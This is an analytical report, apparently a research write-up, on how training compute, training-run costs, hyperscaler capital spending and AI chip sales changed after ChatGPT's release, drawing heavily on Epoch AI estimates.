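GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about 2.8 years later. Over 2.8 years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 4^2.8, or about 48, and growth of 5x a year multiplies it by about 91. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, this gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵, which Epoch rounds to 1 and 3 × 10²⁵. Over the three and a half years from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, the same rates give factors of 128 and 280.

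| Model | Release | Predicted at 4x | Predicted at 5x | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

Training compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra. Both estimates fall within the predicted range.

This fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would be, because Epoch calculated its rates of 4x to 5x a year from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only data up to June 2020, Epoch found that training compute had grown 3.2x a year since 2010 for notable models, and 6.9x for the ten largest. Extending those rates gives about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ for December. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra fall within these ranges, but so would models several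 times larger or smaller.

Gemini Ultra matters here because Google had reassigned staff in response to ChatGPT a year before releasing the model. Epoch tested whether Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration in Google's training compute and found no decisive evidence that it did. Compute for the top models of Google and DeepMind, counted together, had grown 4.9x a year since 2012. The best-scoring break in that trend was in January 2018. Growth after the break was either slower or slightly faster than the long-run rate, depending on whether the fitted line was allowed to jump there. Compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5.3x a year from 2017, and compute for Meta's grew 7.1x a year from 2015, though both estimates have wide intervals.

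### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, because it lasts longer or because each chip is faster. Epoch AI estimated how much each of these contributed among the ten largest models since 2018:

| Component | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
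| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |

Each component's share of the growth is calculated using logarithms because the three components multiply. Multiplying their growth rates gives about 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch lacks one or more of the figures for some models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Among only the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

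Competition could most easily have increased the number of chips, since a company with more money can buy more chips but has to wait for designers to develop faster ones. If chip speed and run length had stayed on trend, doubling the overall growth rate to about 8x a year would have required developers to increase the number of chips per run by 3.4x a year instead of 1.7x. Longer runs can only add to growth temporarily. A three-month run that became 1.53 times as long every year would last 16 months after four years, and a competitor would probably release a better model before it finished.

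These are averages over the whole period since 2018. They cannot show whether companies added chips faster after ChatGPT.

### What the estimates after 2024 can support

Epoch AI's later figures are close to its earlier ones. The page for its list of 428 notable models, which runs to September 2025, gives growth since 2010 as both 4.4x a year and 4.7x a year (90% interval 4.3x to 5.2x). In a summary from the second half of 2026, Epoch AI puts growth among frontier language models since 2020 at about 5x a year (interval 4x to 6x). The May 2024 study had found the same 5x for the largest language models since mid-2020. After two more years of competition, the interval is narrower and the estimate is no higher, although both periods include more than two years from before the race.

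The largest known run in that summary is still Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that it used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record grew about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. xAI was a new competitor and set two records, but it had only a small effect on this growth rate. Without xAI, the largest model in Epoch's list would be OpenAI's GPT-4.5 of February 2025, at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth from GPT-3 would be about 3.9x a year.

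Almost all of the apparent acceleration in this record after ChatGPT's release depends on whether GPT-4 is counted before or after that date. On 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the largest released model was Google's Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Measured by release date, the record grew 2.4x a year from GPT-3 until then, and 7.4x a year from then until Grok 4. But GPT-4 already existed, and OpenAI had not yet released it. If every model had finished training six months before its release, the record at the end of November 2022 would be GPT-4's, and growth would be 4.1x a year before that date and 4.5x a year after it.

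Public estimates of training compute become much scarcer after mid-2025. Epoch's list has no compute estimate for OpenAI's o1, for any Gemini model after 1.5 Pro or for any Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. Ritchie found that almost none of the leading models of the past year had even a rough estimate, and that no company had directly reported the compute of any model on her timeline of leaders. If compute had kept growing 4x a year from GPT-3, the largest training run as of December 2026 would be about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times Grok 4's. The available estimates cannot show whether growth has slowed or someone has trained a larger model without disclosing the compute used.

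On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan credited rapid algorithmic progress, meaning that Anthropic had found ways to get more ability from the same compute. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

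The limit is low compared with the trend. Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in March 2024, used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 4x growth a year, a successor in December 2026 would use about 7 × 10²⁶, while a successor under 10²⁶ would mean growth of less than 2x a year. However, Kaplan gave no figures for individual models and said "most", which allows for exceptions. In the replies to the forum post, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 series, argued that the statement was consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov's guess had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit and typically runs twice as fast on the same chip, so two models with equal FLOP counts may have used different amounts of hardware.

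Kaplan's statement is consistent with Epoch's published figures for Claude, the highest of which is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model from early 2025. But it casts doubt on the method behind some of them, which infers compute from benchmark scores. That method would probably give estimates that are too high for Anthropic's 2026 models.

The statement also implies that a model can now be at the frontier of capability without being at the frontier of training compute, though the two used to coincide. A top-ten list by compute may therefore leave out some of the most capable models. A modest final training run also doesn't mean that a company has cut back on computing power. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of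 that could have gone to experiments and to running models for customers, which a count of final training runs leaves out.

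## Cost of a single training run

If competition led companies to put more chips into each run, the cost of a run should have started to rise faster. Cost grows more slowly than compute because newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so almost every figure is an outside estimate. Two estimates of the same run can differ twentyfold because they count different things.

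### Rent, depreciation and salaries

The simplest method prices a run as if the developer had rented the chips:

cost = chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Rental prices per chip-hour are easy to find, but they tend to be higher than the costs of the largest developers, which usually own their chips or negotiate private rates.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, prefer to count the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as better ones come out. For runs of a few months, the formula for this amortised cost is approximately

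cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, 0.32 is the yearly rate of depreciation, and the value per chip includes a share of the server and network.

Both methods cover only the final run. To estimate the full cost of development, Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2, to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning. They then add staff pay, including company shares. The pay estimate is rough because, for most models, they assumed that a typical contributor listed on the paper spent about 20% of their time on the project, at around $330,000 a year.

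BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, is a good test of cost estimates because its developers disclosed both its chip-hours and its budget. The final run took 1.16 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 133 chip-years. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020, or $31,000 including its share of the server and network, and that hardware would have been worth about $18,000 when training began in March 2022. At an annual depreciation rate of 0.32, the amortised hardware cost is 18,000 × 133 × 0.32, or about $0.8 million, and energy adds little. Renting the chips would have cost about $2 million, at $1.71 an hour. The whole project cost about $3 million and the final run used 37% of its energy, so Cottier and colleagues put the true cost of the run at about $1.2 million, between the two estimates. For Meta's OPT-175B, both methods gave estimates that were too low, with $1.5 million for rental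 and $0.7 million for amortised cost, compared with $2 million based on the developers' log.

The range is much wider for GPT-4 once staff and hardware purchases are included:

| What the estimate counts | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Depreciation and energy, final run | $40 million |
| Cloud rental, final run | About $80 million |
| Hardware depreciation, whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, including staff | About $140 million to $190 million |
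| Buying all the hardware | $800 million |

The rental figure assumes that the two methods' estimates for GPT-4 differ by the average factor, which is about two. The figure that includes staff assumes that hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, the range that Cottier and colleagues found for four models. A competitor would have needed to pay the purchase price up front, but the hardware was still valuable after GPT-4 was finished.

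None of these figures includes the data centre building or the cost of acquiring training data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that the human labour behind the training text, if priced, would cost far more than hardware, energy and engineering.

### Growth up to December 2023

Cottier and colleagues applied the top-ten rule to notable models in Epoch AI's database that were published between October 2015 and December 2023. Epoch AI counted 45 such models with cost estimates in its summary of the study, and the revised paper has 41.

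| Method | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4x | 2.0x to 2.9x |
| The same, without Google's own chips | 22 | 3.0x | 2.4x to 3.7x |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5x | 2.1x to 3.1x |

The two methods disagree about the cost of individual models but agree about growth.

On average, 44% of the amortised cost was spent on AI chips, 29% on other server components, 17% on the network between servers and 9% on energy. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%. The number of listed contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4, but the percentage spent on staff hardly changed because hardware costs rose as well.

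The study provides a baseline for the years before the race but little evidence about the race itself. Its data stop 13 months after ChatGPT's release, and Cottier and colleagues did not fit a separate trend to those months or say how many models fall in them. At least three do, because GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra appear in their charts. GPT-4 is not evidence about the race, because it had finished training by August 2022.

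Extrapolating from GPT-3's training cost gives a rough check on whether the later models were unusually expensive. GPT-3 cost $2.1 million to train, according to Epoch AI's database, as cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). If costs had grown 2.4x a year from there, they would have reached about $24 million by GPT-4's release and $45 million by Gemini Ultra's. The amortised estimates are $40 million for GPT-4, which is above that trend, and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, which is below it.

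Gemini Ultra's position relative to the line depends on the value assigned to Google's TPU chips, which Google does not sell. Cottier and colleagues valued the 2021 version at about $5,200, a compromise between an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,200 and the $12,100 a comparable chip would have cost on the market. At $12,100 per chip, Gemini Ultra would have cost about $70 million and would also be above the line. Cottier and colleagues think their amortised estimates could be wrong by a factor of three or four for ordinary chips and five for TPUs, so neither gap is evidence of a break.

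### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a total of about $390 million. If the three ranges are independent, the 80% interval for the total runs from about $200 million to $750 million. The chip rental cost for GPT-4 was about $80 million, so the cost grew around 2.2x a year between the two models.

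Amortised costs show a similar pattern. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The record therefore grew 2.0x a year if a model from July 2026 holds it, or 2.7x if it dates from Grok 4's release a year earlier. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, cost grew 2.9x a year. The public estimates thus show no acceleration after ChatGPT, though they are too rough to exclude a modest one. If the true increase since GPT-4 were thirtyfold, growth to July 2026 would be 2.8x a year, about the same as the earlier rate.

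Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, gives a higher growth rate for training costs, 3.5x a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the same rate from Epoch as growth since 2020, alongside 2.4x since 2016. The difference between these rates doesn't show that spending accelerated after ChatGPT, because the faster one starts more than two years before its release. The 3.5x rate probably describes language models, whose compute grew about 5x a year while chips improved by about 1.4x a year per dollar, which together imply roughly that rate. The cost of the most expensive run cannot have grown that fast since GPT-4, because it would have risen from GPT-4's $40 million to about $2.6 billion by July 2026, whereas Poleg's tenfold rise implies about $400 million.

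*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading computers used for training also grew steadily, by 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval: 1.8x to 2.1x). The paper attributes the gap between this rate and Cottier's 2.4x partly to longer runs and partly to staff costs. Staff costs cannot explain the gap, because the 2.4x figure excludes them. Longer runs are enough to explain it, because run length grew 1.4x a year and 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7.

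Some earlier forecasts now look too high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that training a frontier model in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion, which is more than the top of the range for GPT-4.5. Cottier and colleagues' trend would reach $1 billion by the start of 2027, and the highest publicly known cost is still less than half of that. But companies may have trained more expensive models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate the cost.

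### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its DeepSeek-V3 model had cost $5.6 million. The model scored close to OpenAI's on some benchmarks, and many people took the figure as proof that American companies were wasting money.

The figure itself is believable. DeepSeek multiplied 2.8 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that would take about 2.6 million H800 chip-hours.

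DeepSeek also said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The fair comparison is with the cost of renting chips for another model's final training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, was trained with 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three to fifteen times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. That is a large saving, but far smaller than the one implied by comparing $5.6 million with the $800 million of hardware used to train GPT-4 or with a company's annual budget.

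DeepSeek-V3 barely affects the cost trend because it used too little compute to enter a top-ten list. The trend measures what companies pay for their largest runs, so it would not fall even if reaching a given level of ability became much cheaper.

### Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The final run has become a small part of what companies spend on developing models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of released models with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies:

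| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training text written by other models), basic research and models the companies never released. If DeepSeek divided its spending in similar proportions, a $5.6 million final run would correspond to roughly $25 million to $60 million of R&D compute.

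These percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's percentage falls to 12.2% if its video models are excluded. OpenAI's total comes from press reports of investor documents that included projections for the end of 2024. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

For models of GPT-4's generation, Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 implies that the final run took about 45% of development compute. The 2024 figure of about 10% is much lower, but the two are not fully comparable because the first covers work on a single model, whereas the second covers everything a company's researchers did, including work on later models. There is other evidence that research has come to require more compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's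 Llama 3, and found that the compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled each year.

Reinforcement learning makes the cost of a run harder to define. OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o, so o1's cost could include GPT-4o's pretraining or only the training added afterwards. Epoch assumed that the added training used between 1% and 30% of the base model's training compute. When Grok 3 was among the largest runs, The Decoder reported that the reasoning phase of training typically used 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, at most about a hundredth of Grok 3's total. A model could therefore improve a great deal while the cost of its final run hardly changed. Each operation also costs more in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which keeps the chips less busy. Denain and Wu assume utilisation rates that make each operation roughly twice as expensive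 as in pretraining.

The cost of a single training run can be a poor guide to a company's overall effort. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch thinks OpenAI avoided a larger run partly because strong market pressure made the extra time hard to justify, so competition may have made this run smaller.

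The gap is even wider at Anthropic. On Denain and Wu's assumptions, renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Kaplan gave as the upper limit for most of the company's 2026 models, would cost about $260 million. It would cost less on newer chips and more if much of the run was reinforcement learning. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly for R&D, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). One such run would have been about 3% of that spending.

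## Industry spending and the computing power it bought

If final training runs are such a small part of what developers spend on computing, the race may have had a larger effect on the rest of that spending. The biggest buyers of computing power are Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which build data centres for themselves and for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They report this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

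### Capital spending before and after 2022

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' capex for each quarter, including equipment acquired through finance leases. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on the same analyst's website, Platformonomics, gives the 2025 totals and growth rates from which each company's earlier figures can be calculated. All figures are in billions of dollars, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

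| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 84 | 135 | 79 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 51 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 35 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 45 | 170 |
| Total | 155 | 251 | 416 | over 210 | 720 to 740 |

The four companies spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2023. Their combined capital spending grew 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and their guidance implies growth of about 75% in 2026.

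The rise began at different times at the four companies. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, increased its capex by 45% in 2023. Meta and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, cut theirs that year, and Google's had been flat or falling for a few years. Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year after its "code red" to materially speed up its building. This order fits the race hypothesis fairly well, since the company closest to ChatGPT moved first.

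The four companies' capex grew roughly 25% a year before the race, compared with 60% to 75% a year afterward. The earlier rate can be estimated from the same source, which puts their cumulative capex since 2001 at $1.6 trillion by the end of 2025. That leaves about $780 billion for the years up to 2022. Under steady growth by a factor *g*, total spending to date equals the latest year's spending times *g*/(*g* − 1). If the companies spent about as much in 2022 as in 2023, the ratio is 780/155, or about 5, and *g* is 1.25. Measuring later growth from the low point in 2023 exaggerates the change somewhat, but even from 2022 capex grows about 47% a year through 2026. The acceleration looks real, and a general boom in corporate investment doesn't explain it. According to S&P Global (2026), these four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of capex in the S&P 500 index of large American companies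 in 2020 and 30% in 2025.

Epoch AI built a more consistent series for the same five companies from their regulatory filings, because each company defines capex differently when it talks to investors. Epoch found that their capex grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 66% to 78%. It did not test for a break in the trend, and its series has only five quarters before that period, too few to estimate an earlier growth rate for comparison. Extending the trend, Epoch projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

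The companies can no longer pay for this growth out of their earnings alone. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of the cash its business generated, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. In 2025, Amazon spent $38 billion of its capex outside AWS, on warehouses and trucks, for example. For 2026, the research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of the largest cloud companies' capex would be for AI, according to Silicon Canals. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) applies the same percentage to a forecast of $600 billion for five companies, which leaves $150 billion for ordinary cloud services and everything else. These are outside estimates,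 because the companies don't disclose the split. Even the AI part includes a lot of equipment used to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

### From a dollar of capex to usable computation

Cloud companies spend around 60 cents of each dollar they invest on equipment. Servers and other IT equipment made up 57% of the $68 billion of physical assets that Microsoft added in the second half of 2025, and buildings made up 39%, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet put 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking and the rest into data centres. If AI chips make up about half the cost of the equipment, as they did in Cottier and colleagues' study of training costs, they account for about 30 cents of each dollar invested.

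Sales figures lead to a similar estimate. Buyers worldwide spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. The five largest cloud companies owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. If they also accounted for 71% of this spending, they spent about $140 billion on AI chips, a little under 30% of their combined capex of nearly $500 billion.

The supplier keeps a large part of those 30 cents as profit. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026, a net margin of 56%, according to pq-cybarg's *SEC EDGAR Primary-Source Figures*. If the chips came from Nvidia, about 17 of the 30 cents would be profit. Google and Amazon avoid much of this margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e provides 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The comparison favors Google's chip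 because it is priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a market price. But a company that switches to its own chips can still get more computing power without spending more.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for such totals, but chips can't be used until they are installed in a building with enough power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Even chips in operation run well below their top speed, at about a third of it in DeepSeek-V3's training run.

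Reported capex can also change without any change in what a company plans to build. Amazon raised its 2026 guidance from about $200 billion to $220 billion and attributed the increase to the higher cost of memory. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) explains that Microsoft lowered its figure from $190 billion to $175 billion in July 2026 because an accounting change moved some future data centre leases out of capex. Meta owns only 20% of two data centre projects with an expected cost of $41 billion and will lease the buildings, so most of that cost will never appear in its capex.

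### Spending and delivered compute in 2025

Delivered compute, the capacity that is installed and usable, can therefore grow at a very different rate from spending. Epoch AI provides the numbers for a real example. It estimates how much buyers spent on AI chips each quarter, in 2025 dollars, and how much performance they got for it. These are the yearly totals:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
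| Spending on AI chips | $39 billion | $120 billion | $196 billion |
| Performance per dollar (2023 = 1) | 1 | 1.23 | 2.35 |
| Computing power sold (2023 = 1) | 1 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

Spending grew 1.63x in 2025. Each dollar bought 1.91 times as much performance as in 2024, mainly because buyers had moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. The computing power sold therefore grew 1.63 × 1.91, or 3.1x. If the chips took one quarter to install, those that came into use in 2025 were sold between October 2024 and September 2025, and together had 3.3 times the computing power of the previous year's. Epoch had earlier estimated that newly installed computing power grew 2.7x. The four companies' capex grew only 1.7x, so using it to measure AI computing power would understate the growth on either figure.

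Spending and the computing power it buys sometimes grow at the same rate. Between the first and last quarters of 2023, chip spending roughly quadrupled and performance per dollar hardly changed, so the computing power sold also roughly quadrupled. Because component prices have risen in 2026, part of that year's growth in capital spending will have bought no extra computing power.

### The surge in chip sales in 2023

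Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for the next generation of chips.

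Spending on AI chips rose in 2023 before any general increase in capex. Buyers worldwide spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter and $15.5 billion in the last, while the four companies' total capex averaged $39 billion a quarter. Other firms bought some of the chips, so these figures don't measure the four companies' AI spending. But Meta and AWS were cutting capex that year, and Platformonomics describes Meta as redirecting its spending towards AI while it did so. A company can change what it orders much faster than it can expand its construction programme, so looking only at total capex would miss this first response.

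The main rival explanation for the surge is the H100, which Nvidia began to sell in volume around the same time. The H100's share of AI chip spending rose from about half to 86% during 2023. But a better chip alone would not normally make buyers spend four times as much, and the H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 it replaced. Blackwell chips were a much larger improvement in 2025, yet spending on AI chips rose by only 63% that year. The comparison is imperfect because chip supply limited sales in both periods and the H100 also made large clusters easier to build. Still, it suggests that most of the 2023 surge came from new demand for AI.

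The supply of AI chips could grow quickly because the chip industry was already large. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that, before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and that factories can easily switch to new designs. Switching from gaming chips to AI chips can make supply grow very fast for a while, but the industry can do it only once. By 2026, rental prices for four-year-old H100s were rising because demand had exceeded supply.

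The 2023 surge is probably the clearest sign of a response to ChatGPT in any spending series, because it was large, came soon after the release and was mostly extra money. But it has no good baseline, because Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. That leaves too few quarters before the surge to fit a trend, and the sixfold rate describes only a single year.

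An older series goes back further, although it covers only Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips from 2017 to 2024 and found growth of 2.3x a year since 2019. These are the growth factors for each year, calculated from its quarterly table:

| Year | Growth in installed Nvidia computing power |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.1x |
| 2020 | 2.5x |
| 2021 | 2.4x |
| 2022 | 2.6x |
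| 2023 | 1.7x |
| 2024 | 2.7x |

The stock of computing power did not surge in 2023, and it grew 2.1x a year over 2023 and 2024, slightly below the trend. One reason is that the stock includes every working chip from earlier years, so it responds slowly to new sales. Installation also takes time. Quarterly additions fell for a year from late 2022 and passed their earlier peak only in the last quarter of 2023. The surge in sales therefore probably started from an unusually low point, and some of the sixfold growth was a recovery.

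The older series may understate what happened in 2023. Epoch AI could trace only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales to known data centres and had to assume that the rest contained the same mix of chips. Its newer series, which covers all designers, shows total capacity growing 3.3x a year since 2022. Some of that growth comes from wider coverage, because the series adds Google's chips in 2023 and other designers' in 2024, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier 2.3x.

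Quarterly sales look most like a temporary burst of growth. If sales would otherwise have grown 2.5x in 2023, the burst left them about 2.4 times as high as they would have been, equivalent to around eleven months of growth at that rate.

### What the leading developers use

Only part of this capacity goes to the companies that train frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta share theirs with the rest of the business. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025:

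| User | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |
| World total in operation | 12 to 16 million |

OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, and all five developers together probably used less than half. The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives that figure a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives 1.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta rest on rough guesses about how each company divides its chips. The remaining capacity runs smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many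 other kinds of AI.

OpenAI's data centre power grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew around 4x a year. The world's grew about 3x in 2025, so OpenAI's share was rising. Its disclosures begin a year after ChatGPT's release, so they do not show whether its growth changed then.

S&P Global estimates that each gigawatt of capacity takes $25 billion to $30 billion of capital. At that rate, building 1.9 gigawatts would cost roughly $48 billion to $57 billion. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion. The cloud companies pay for construction in advance and recover the money over years of rent, so their capital spending can surge well before a developer's own spending does.

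Developers also divide their compute between research and serving customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill on research and development in 2024, and a projected $9 billion of its 2025 bill. Research's share of the bill fell from roughly three quarters to 55%, while spending on serving customers rose about fourfold, from under $2 billion to over $7 billion. These shares are approximate because they combine press reports with a projection. Anthropic, which had fewer customers, spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training.

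### Why the largest run need not have surged

By a rough calculation, the final training run of a frontier model uses a very small share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 11% of the operating total at the end of 2025, based on the higher estimate of that total. If it used 55% of its compute for research, and a tenth of that for final runs, as in 2024, all its final runs together took about 0.6% of the world's AI compute. A developer could double that share by moving a small part of its chips from experiments to final runs, or halve it even while its total spending rose sharply. How developers divide their chips can therefore affect the size of the largest run far more than a year's growth in the world's supply.

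Competition can raise total spending without making the largest training run any bigger. Suppose one company has a cluster of 100,000 chips and four rivals each build one of the same size. Total spending has risen fivefold, but the largest run any of them can carry out is unchanged. Something like this happened after 2022, as Meta, xAI and others built their own large data centres. Serving more users also increases spending on chips without requiring a larger model.

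A training run depends more directly on how many chips one developer can connect. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or 2.5x a year, growing much faster than their cost. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. This may be an acceleration, but the newer series is short, and it begins when xAI opened Colossus 1, an unusually large site. It also measures whole data centres, which may serve customers as well as train models.

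The surge may also have helped sustain the existing growth in training compute. From 2019 to 2024, installed Nvidia computing power grew 2.3x a year, while training compute at the frontier grew about 4x a year. Developers could keep training compute growing faster only by using a growing share of the world's chips or running them for longer. Without the extra chips bought from 2023, they might have reached a limit sooner, and growth in training compute would then have slowed.

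Developers' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips forever. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five years. After that, their compute could keep quadrupling each year only if the industry more than doubled its spending every year.

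## Delays between investment decisions and finished models

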